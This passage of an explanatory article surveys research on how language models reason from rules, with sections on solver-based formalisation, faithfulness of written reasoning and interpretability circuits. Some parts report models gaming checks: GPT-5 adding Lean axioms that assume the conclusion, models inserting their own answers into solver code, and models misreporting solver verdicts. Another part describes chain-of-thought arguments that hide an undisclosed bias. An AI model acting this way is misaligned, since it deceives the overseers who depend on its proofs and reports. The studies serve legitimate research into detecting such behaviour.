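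OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning about every post is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which posts its Safety Reasoner examines.

### Vague rules and disagreement among experts

Ines's airline defines an oversize bag as one over 158 centimetres. If its rule instead covered "unusually large" bags, two experienced employees could disagree about hers even if both reasoned well. The US Supreme Court had to settle a dispute of this kind in *Nix v. Hedden*, over whether tomatoes were "vegetables" under a customs law. The parties disagreed about the premise "tomatoes are vegetables", so careful reasoning from that premise and "vegetables are taxable" could not have decided the case. Blair-Stanek and colleagues mention it as an example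 of the ambiguity that SARA avoids.

*LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks that includes SARA, describes SARA as an approximation of real statutory reasoning, in which the answer is usually not strictly yes or no. That simplification makes SARA's results easier to interpret. The rules determine the answer to a tax case or the amount of a baggage fee, so a model that gets one wrong has either misread something or reasoned badly.

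The immigration appeals are less clear-cut, because the correct answer is whatever the appeals office decided after weighing several legal criteria. In every successful appeal, the office either overturned an earlier official decision or sent it back for reconsideration, sometimes because of missing evidence or a procedural error. A model's answer that differs from the office's decision may be a mistake, or it may be a judgement that some trained officials would share. The same uncertainty affects moderation policies that use words like "graphic" or "harmful", and OpenAI's report gives no figure for how often human experts agreed on the labels.

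A test could distinguish a model's errors from reasonable disagreements over vague terms by having several experts decide each case independently. If the experts agree and the model answers differently, the model is probably wrong. If the experts disagree, a good response would identify the vague term and explain how the decision depends on it.

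## Translating premises into formal logic for a solver

A model that gets Ines's baggage fee wrong may have misinterpreted a rule, or it may have drawn the wrong conclusion from rules it interpreted correctly. One way to separate these errors is to have the model only translate the premises into a logical or programming language, a step called formalisation. A conventional program called a solver then works out what follows from them.

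### From three sentences to an answer

Take the parcel problem again, with its road rule for parcels over 20 kilograms and its 26-kilogram parcel for Oslo. The model writes two premises and a statement to test:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Parcel}(x) \land \text{Weight}(x) > 20 \rightarrow \text{Road}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{Parcel}(\text{oslo}) \land \text{Weight}(\text{oslo}) = 26$$

$$\text{Road}(\text{oslo})\,?$$

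The first line reads "for every x, if x is a parcel and weighs more than 20, then x travels by road". The solver adds the denial of the last line to the premises and checks whether they can all be true together. They can't, so the premises entail that the parcel travels by road. If they could, the solver would run the same check with the last line itself. The last line would be false if it couldn't be true together with the premises, and unknown if the premises allowed it to be either true or false. The model or a few lines of code then turn the result back into English.

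The solver makes no logical errors, but it uses only the formulas it is given. If the model omits Parcel(oslo), the rule no longer applies to this parcel and the solver returns "unknown". Wrong answers therefore usually come from the translation, so the method helps diagnose errors as well as improve answers.

The method in this form dates from 2023, when *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues) used four kinds of solver for different kinds of problem and sent any error message back to the model so that it could correct its formulas. Across five sets of problems, this did 39.2% better on average than asking the model directly and 18.4% better than chain-of-thought prompting.

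*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had the model translate each problem into formal logic ten times and took a majority vote over the solver's results. With GPT-4, this method solved 98.3% of a sample of ProofWriter problems, 26 percentage points more than chain-of-thought prompting. On FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in more natural English, it solved 72.5% and chain-of-thought prompting solved 75.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

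On FOLIO, GPT-4 sometimes affirmed the consequent when it reasoned with a chain of thought, whereas it omitted obvious facts when it wrote formulas for the solver. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas left out the fact that Harry is a person, so the solver could not conclude that he gained knowledge.

### Programs that run but state the wrong problem

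A formalisation can fail because the solver can't run it, or because it runs but describes a different problem. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure on 230 questions from the US law school admission test, such as which of five arrangements is compatible with a list of conditions. Error messages help mainly with programs that don't run. After up to two repairs, 97% of GPT-4o's programs ran, but fewer than half of those gave the right answer.

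Their method tries to catch the second kind in four steps:

1. The model drafts a plan in ordinary language, listing the people or objects, the values they can take, and how to express each condition. It does this 20 times, with some randomness, so that the plans differ.
2. It writes a program from each plan and repairs it up to twice if it doesn't run.
3. The solver tests all five options under each program. The system discards the program if no option fits or if several do.
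4. The remaining programs vote.

GPT-4 got 78.4% of the questions right this way, compared with 35.1% using a chain of thought. Most of the gain came from the third step. Without it, 20 drafts reached only 45.1%. With GPT-4o, the method used about 125,000 tokens per question, compared with 2,000 for one chain of thought. But the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since a vote among 20 of GPT-4o's chains of thought, which used 40,000 tokens, got only 38% right.

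The filter works so well partly because each exam question has exactly one right option. A refund request, by contrast, may satisfy no rule or two conflicting ones. Even on exam questions, the filter accepts a program that misstates the problem but still leaves exactly one option. In 16 of the 51 questions GPT-4 still got wrong, some programs passed the filter but none had the right answer.

Newer models gain less from the solver. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 83.0% to 93.8% with ten drafts, but Kimi K2.5 scored 95.7% with a chain of thought and 95.4% with the drafts. Ni and colleagues also found eight wrong labels in the test and one question attached to the wrong text, so a flawless reasoner would score only about 96%, which left the solver almost no room to improve Kimi K2.5's score.

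### Small models with a prover

The 2026 syllogism competition suits this method because its sentences are simple. Fu and colleagues got their perfect score by using text patterns and a language model to identify each syllogism's form, then looking it up in a table of valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a similar system, in which Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each argument as sentences like "All B are A" and ordinary code checked the form against a table. Gemini 3 Flash alone judged 98.4% of the English syllogisms correctly, so the table corrected only a few errors.

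Smaller models benefit more. Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, translate one sentence at a time, and an automatic prover judge validity. On their own test data, they varied who drew the conclusion:

| What the system does | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the English argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model writes formulas, then judges them | 79.2% | 20.2 |
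| Model writes formulas, prover judges them | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the model's translation task is the same in both. Using a prover instead of the model for the reasoning step removed about four-fifths of the errors, so the formulas were mostly good and the model was bad at reasoning from them. The model still showed belief bias when it wrote in symbols, perhaps because the formulas contained words like "bird" and "computer".

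Akinfaderin and Diallo had much less success with a solver alone, which classified 74.7% of syllogisms correctly. It was right on 97.6% of the invalid ones but only 52.2% of the valid ones. The paper attributes this gap to errors in translation. For example, from "There are no humans that are not made of glass", the model apparently extracted "no humans are made of glass". In another argument, it treated "birds" and "the class of birds" as two different things. Such mistakes usually break a valid argument and rarely make an invalid one valid, so the solver rejected too many arguments.

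Results improved when the solver was used only to settle three-to-two splits among five combinations of model and prompt. Its answer replaced the majority answer 30 times and was correct in 19 of those cases.

### Where solving directly did better

On scheduling problems, translation can introduce more errors than the solver removes. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested six models on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic grid puzzles, with 100 problems of each type. The models either solved a problem directly or wrote a program to solve it, which they could revise up to five times. Writing a program did worse than solving directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type according to the paper's summary, and in 16 according to its detailed counts. For the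 four reasoning models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, it did worse in 12 of 16.

Most of the faulty programs that ran contained a wrongly stated condition. One program, for instance, defined a meeting time as 9:16 instead of 9:18. The solver can then find a schedule that fits the wrong condition without giving an error message.

Amonkar and colleagues read 160 samples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and found that the models often tried to solve the problem themselves before writing any code. Sometimes they put their own answer into the program, so running it did not check whether the answer was right.

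When models translated problems into formal logic, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, their accuracy on the fifth of the problems with the most conditions was less than half of that on the fifth with the fewest. In theory, extra conditions should make translating a problem only slightly harder compared with solving it, because each one adds one more line to write but multiplies the combinations to search.

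Better prompts might narrow the gap. Amonkar and colleagues showed the models the required format but no example of a translated problem. In the Draft-and-Prune experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% when the prompt included three worked examples.

### Checking the translation

A proof or a solver's verdict can look more trustworthy than it is. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Lean also accepts axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, and it doesn't check whether they match the original English.

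Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and the proof together. But when they fixed the translation first and asked for the proof separately, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of these, it assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the two stages exposes such additions, but not DeepSeek-R1's typical error, which was to mistranslate a premise at the start and then prove the conclusion correctly from the mistranslated premise.

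Contracts raise a further problem because lawyers rely on unwritten assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled examples from real confidentiality agreements by strict entailment. One agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". By their standard, this clause doesn't entail that spoken information may be covered, because no premise states that speech is a form of disclosure. A solver reveals such gaps, but someone still has to decide which assumptions the parties would accept.

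Wang and colleagues also asked five models to report the solver's result for formulas the models had written. The models often reported a definite verdict when the real solver returned "neutral" for the same formulas. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. A system that relies on a solver should therefore run it and read the output directly.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English and a solver, rather than a language model, to check each formula. The grammar generates the possible readings of a sentence, and the solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. "Every student read a book" has two readings, since the students may or may not have read the same book, and the check accepts either.

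When every sentence in a problem had to pass the check, all the system's answers were correct on three standard tests. However, it answered only 25.5% of the problems in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker. Programs generated the sentences in these tests, and Clark and Katz adapted the check to each test's conventions, so the check would probably pass far fewer sentences from a contract.

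### Translating a policy once

A company that applies the same policy to thousands of customers can translate it once and reuse the result. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) does this for the airline, tax and basketball rules from RuleArena and for a workplace conduct policy. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into a logic program that allows defaults and exceptions. For each case, another model filled in a form with the facts, without seeing the policy, and a solver applied the program to them. The table compares the accuracy of this method, in percent, with that of a model given the whole policy and no worked example.

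| | GPT-OSS-120B, policy in prompt | GPT-OSS-120B, with solver | Granite-4.1 8B, policy in prompt | Granite-4.1 8B, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 38 | 100 | 1 | 61 |
| Income tax | 7 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Basketball transactions | 25 | 48 | 32 | 36 |
| Workplace conduct | 95 | 96 | 96 | 93 |

The airline result held up when Nair and colleagues reworded the cases or added distracting details (98%, against 27% with the policy in the prompt). It also agrees with Dou and colleagues' finding that programs greatly improved the best score on hard baggage problems. But the size of the gain may be misleading, because the answers given with the policy in the prompt averaged only 63 tokens for the airline cases, too few to write out much of a calculation. More written reasoning might have raised those scores.

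All four models that Nair and colleagues tested scored 31% on tax, with identical scores at each of the three difficulty levels (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same mistakes in filling in a form, so the errors probably come from Claude's translation of the tax rules, which all four used. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of the translated policies have gaps. A faulty translation affects every case, but a person has to correct it only once.

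Other errors came from the forms. Granite copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final tax by $1,956.

For workplace conduct, the solver made no consistent difference. The rules are simple, such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol", and the difficult part is deciding whether a message describes a violation. Granite flagged a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks company policy, apparently because the reminder mentioned the forbidden behaviour. The model makes this judgement when it fills in the form, and the solver cannot correct it afterwards. The models also scored at least 95% without a solver, so there was little room for improvement.

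### Errors of reading and errors of inference

Whether errors come mainly from translation or inference depends on the model and the text. On simple sentences, older and smaller models mostly failed at inference. The prover removed about three-quarters of the errors that Qwen3 4B made when judging syllogisms alone, and a solver removed over nine-tenths of GPT-4's errors on the ProofWriter sample. On scheduling problems, however, the reasoning models usually searched for a solution more reliably than they wrote down the conditions. The tax scores also suggest that translation was the weaker step.

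These comparisons exaggerate how often models misread, because a model can understand a sentence and still write a bad formula. Kartáč and colleagues normally had Qwen3 4B write its formulas in LaTeX, a common notation for mathematics, and used a simple program to convert them to the prover's notation. When the model had to write in the prover's notation itself, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 86.0%, and 18% of the formulas contained syntax errors. The English sentences were the same, so the change in notation alone caused the drop of about ten points.

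## What written reasoning and internal activations show

A solver's answer always follows from its formulas, but a model answering by itself may reach a correct answer without deriving it from the premises. Researchers check for this by examining the reasoning the model writes and the numbers it computes internally.

### Deleting steps from written reasoning

Suppose a model writes three steps about the Oslo parcel: it weighs 26 kilograms, 26 is more than 20, so the rule sends it by road. A researcher can delete the second step, shuffle the steps, or show the model only one of them, and then ask for the answer again. If the answer stays the same every time, the model may not have needed the steps.

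Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran these tests on 16 models. They used up to six kinds of question, such as classifying a review as positive or negative and solving a school mathematics problem. They treated each sentence of a model's reasoning as a step. The table shows how often deleting a step changed the answer, and how often the model gave its original answer when it saw only one step.

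| Model | Reviews: changed by deletion | Reviews: same from one step | Mathematics: changed by deletion | Mathematics: same from one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

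Most steps were unnecessary to most models' answers. On reviews, 14 of 15 models kept their answer after at least 60% of deletions. Shuffling the steps changed GPT-5.4's answers to 0.1% of the reviews and 2.5% of the mathematics problems. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. They think reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps, because o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used theirs more than the other models did.

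The figures for o4-mini look wrong, though. A review is either positive or negative, so a coin toss would reproduce the original answer half the time. When o4-mini saw a single step, it reproduced its answer only 1.6% of the time, although the prompt still contained the review. More likely, many of its replies were blank or unreadable and the test counted them as changed answers. Kimi K2.5's results have the same problem. Without written reasoning, it got only 3% of the reviews right. Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign that it can't answer without written reasoning, but even a model that couldn't tell good reviews from bad would get about half right. So this study is weak evidence about the effect of training.

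The low rates are more trustworthy, because unreadable replies would have raised them. But none of the six question types mainly tests inference from rules in the prompt. One clue is also often enough to classify a review. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, deletions changed Claude Opus's answer 35% of the time, compared with 3% for reviews with a single clue.

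### Missing steps and planted errors

If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have used that step when it was present. The prompt still contains the question, so a model that loses the step "26 is more than 20" can compare the numbers again. It may also find the answer in a later step. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, a medical diagnosis, the last of 11 steps states the answer.

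They reply that if a model had $k$ separate routes to an answer, a deletion could disrupt at most one route in $k$. The share $N$ of deletions that change the answer would then satisfy

$$N \le \frac{1}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \le \frac{1}{N}.$$

For GPT-5.4 on reviews, $N$ is 0.1%, so the formula gives a maximum of 1,000 routes. It gives no minimum, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the model would need an absurd number of routes, at least 1,000. Two complete routes are enough to make any one deletion harmless.

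Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found that models often fill in missing steps. They gave 13 models the beginnings of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, then altered versions of the same beginnings, using 100 problems for each type of alteration. When they removed steps and asked for the answer, nine of the models were exactly as accurate as before. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote out the missing steps. Ministral 3B, a small model, guessed in one example, and its overall accuracy fell from 78% to 63%.

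They also planted a false calculation in the solutions, which hurt small models much more than large ones:

| Model | Right after a correct beginning | Right after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half of them away. The altered solution gives 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, so the written step affected its answer. In another problem, the altered solution gives 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, used 33 and got the right total. Mistral Large also used the right number, but its response did not identify the wrong step.

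Planted errors therefore show that a model can use a written step, but a correct answer despite the error is harder to interpret. The model may have checked the step and rejected it, or solved the problem without relying on it. Either way, the user gets the right answer, and the step would look unnecessary in a deletion test.

An error can also mislead a model that doesn't copy it. In one problem, the model must work out how many squats someone will do if they start with 30 and add 5 each day. After the correct steps, Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted a statement that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use that sum, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase grew, and answered 60 instead of 45.

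### Letting the model continue after a deletion

A better test removes a sentence from the model's reasoning, lets the model continue, and repeats this many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a version that resamples until the deleted content stops reappearing, then compares the answers with and without that content. The number of attempts needed measures how strongly the model tends to restore it. Important statements of a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects on the answer.

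In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) also used resampling to study two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 and 8 billion parameters. Sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A model can easily redo a calculation, but a different plan may lead it to different calculations.

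Simpler tests miss such differences. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting single steps or replacing them with filler gave mostly negative results. It attributes these results to redundancy, since the models could recover the answer from other steps.

Some written steps do seem to contribute little. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) introduces a score that, as Basu and Chakraborty describe it, measures a step's effect both when the other steps are intact and when they are altered. Altering the other steps should reveal the importance of some steps that seem unnecessary only because another step repeats them. By this score, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi K2.6 wrote for a set of mathematics problems had almost no effect on its answers. Across the study's eleven models, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely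 preserved performance.

Reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers, as it did for GPT-5.4 on the ordering problems, even if some written steps are idle. But a reader can't assume that each written reason contributed to the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The researchers suspect that the models had a preference for "yes" or "no" that they didn't mention in their arguments. Such contradictions occurred at rates of up to 13% in widely used models, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on.

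### A circuit for syllogisms

When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it passes each token through a stack of layers. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation to see whether the answer changes.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used interventions to study how GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, completes this syllogism:

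> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are…

The correct continuation is C, and the tempting wrong one is B. They measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the probability of C divided by the probability of B, and then traced it in three runs:

1. They ran the model on the syllogism and recorded its activations.
2. They changed the second B to an unused letter, so that the premises became "All A are B. All D are C" and C no longer followed.
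3. They ran the altered version again, but replaced one activation with its value from the first run. If the preference for C returned, that activation carried information that the model needed.

They found a circuit, meaning a small set of components that together produce the behaviour. Early heads repeat the first premise, which favours B. Other heads then detect that B occurs twice, and one of them suppresses it. Finally, further heads carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the model's answer.

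The circuit also worked with different letters, with numbers and with "each" in place of "all", so it doesn't depend on having memorized particular sentences. But it isn't a general rule of logic, because repeating a premise and suppressing the repeated term might also produce the invalid conclusion "all A are C" from "All A are B. All C are B". The tests included only valid forms, so they couldn't reveal this mistake. GPT-2 Medium also reasoned poorly. It completed the valid form discussed earlier correctly only 67% of the time, and reached 60% on just four of the 15 valid forms tested.

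When the premises used real words and were true, such as "all men are humans", the circuit alone could still largely reproduce the model's performance. With false premises, such as "all people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer enough, so other heads must have contributed.

To look for those influences, Kim and colleagues changed only the subject, for example replacing "pilots" in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." This shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond". On average, the change made almost no difference when the terms were letters, but when they were words it lowered the preference for the correct answer by about three times its original size, though the effect varied widely between examples. They conclude that knowledge from training contaminates the circuit, which is a plausible source of the content effect.

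*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports something similar in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, identifying attention heads that respond to a problem's subject matter. A statistical model that included predictions from three of these heads explained most of the variation in people's answers to the same problems. It also allowed for differences between the scenarios, so the heads may not account for all of the variation it explained.

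### Finding and applying a rule

A prompt with several rules requires a further step, because the model has to find the right one. Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied this with problems like the following:

- Rules: If A or B is true, so is C. If D is true, so is E.
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: Is C true or false?

The model has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". If the question asks about E instead, the proof has to begin with the fact about D. Hong and colleagues changed the question in this way to find the components that guide the model's choice of which fact to start with.

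Gemma 2 9B solves these problems mainly with four groups of attention heads, 13 heads in all. The first group finds the rule whose conclusion matches the question, and the second carries that information forward. The third finds the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the letter that begins the proof. To test whether these heads were enough, Hong and colleagues let them work normally and gave all the other heads their activations from the version with the changed question. The model kept 94% of its preference for the correct letter. When any one group was left out, the preference nearly disappeared or reversed.

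Hong and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 2 27B also had heads that responded to whether a rule said "and" or "or". All three models processed the rules mostly after the question appeared, which Hong and colleagues call lazy reasoning.

This is the most direct evidence here that a model can answer by finding a supplied rule and applying it to supplied facts. Because the letters are arbitrary, the model can't know the answer from training. But the analysis covers only the first word of a short proof, and the models had seen several worked examples. They also weren't very reliable, with 70% to 86% of their proofs correct.

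Later work extends these findings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers more types of rule and problems with several steps. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) examines written deductions by five models with up to 30 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of the next rule appeared to depend heavily on one attention head.

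### Validity and plausibility in similar directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues, whose tests showed strong belief bias in models that answered without reasoning, also looked for its cause in the activations. The activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. To find a direction for validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations just before the model answered "valid", and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid":

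$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}.$$

They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from the model's judgements of whether single statements were true or false.

The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. As controls, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the validity direction with the directions for two other judgements, whether a request was harmless and whether one term was more general than another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the match isn't just a general tendency towards positive answers.

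They then steered the models by adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it. Adding the plausibility direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and subtracting it could do the reverse. The validity direction could change judgements of whether a statement was true. In some late layers, steering along the plausibility direction reversed a large share of validity judgements, and steering along the validity direction reversed a large share of judgements about truth.

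Across ten models, those with more similar directions tended to show a larger content effect. However, a chain of thought reduced the content effect without making the directions significantly less similar, so the similarity can't be the whole explanation. The activations also came from just before the answer, so the directions may partly reflect the words "valid" and "true" that the model was about to write, which have related meanings.

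Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They took the difference between a model's average activations when it judged validity and when it judged plausibility, then added 1.5 times that difference to its activations. For Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model had made almost no mistakes on arguments where logic and belief agreed, so the intervention must have added errors there while removing others.

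Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models represent an argument's validity and the truth of its premises so similarly because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so training puts little pressure on a model to distinguish them. They haven't tested this explanation.

### Small models and short problems

The syllogism circuit comes from a model released in 2019, and Kim and colleagues checked it in others with no more than about 1.5 billion parameters. The other studies use models with up to about 30 billion. Even in that range, details differ. The Qwen models that Kim and colleagues examined, for instance, suppressed the repeated term at a different place in the sentence.

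The problems are also short, and the model often has to predict only a single word. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and return to an earlier idea several times, which makes it much harder to trace how one premise affected the answer. No study described here gives a comparable account of how the largest reasoning models reach their answers. Outside researchers can't run these interventions on models whose parameters are secret. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. Basu and Chakraborty could therefore delete steps only from the reasoning that the companies let users see.

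### The dispute over whether models reason

The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agree that reasoning models produce significant, correct results. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. But the researchers disagree about what the written reasoning contributes.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks language models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the written steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, and thinks their meaning may hardly matter. In 2025, his research group replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal task didn't suffer. William Merrill and colleagues had found in 2024 that even strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable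 chain of thought.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismisses the results from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple as the product of a training quirk, and says models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. Even if he is right about how far a model can get before it fails, that doesn't establish whether its written steps describe how it reached the answer.

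If meaningless text works as well as real reasoning steps, as Kambhampati's evidence suggests, the text isn't the argument that leads to the answer. The model could still be drawing inferences in its activations, and Hong and colleagues found signs of this in a model before it had written any of its proof.

Retrieval also doesn't easily explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect results on short programs in which plus meant minus, because the model can't have seen many such programs in training. Kambhampati could answer that the model retrieves general procedures and adapts them to each case, but then it's unclear how retrieval differs from applying a rule. However, anyone who says that these models reason as people do has to explain why a change of wording or an irrelevant rule can still alter their answers.

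Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that the process matters most when nobody can easily check the result. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the model found it, but a shop that lets a model decide refunds usually can't verify every decision. The shop needs some assurance that the model will apply the policy correctly to the next customer.
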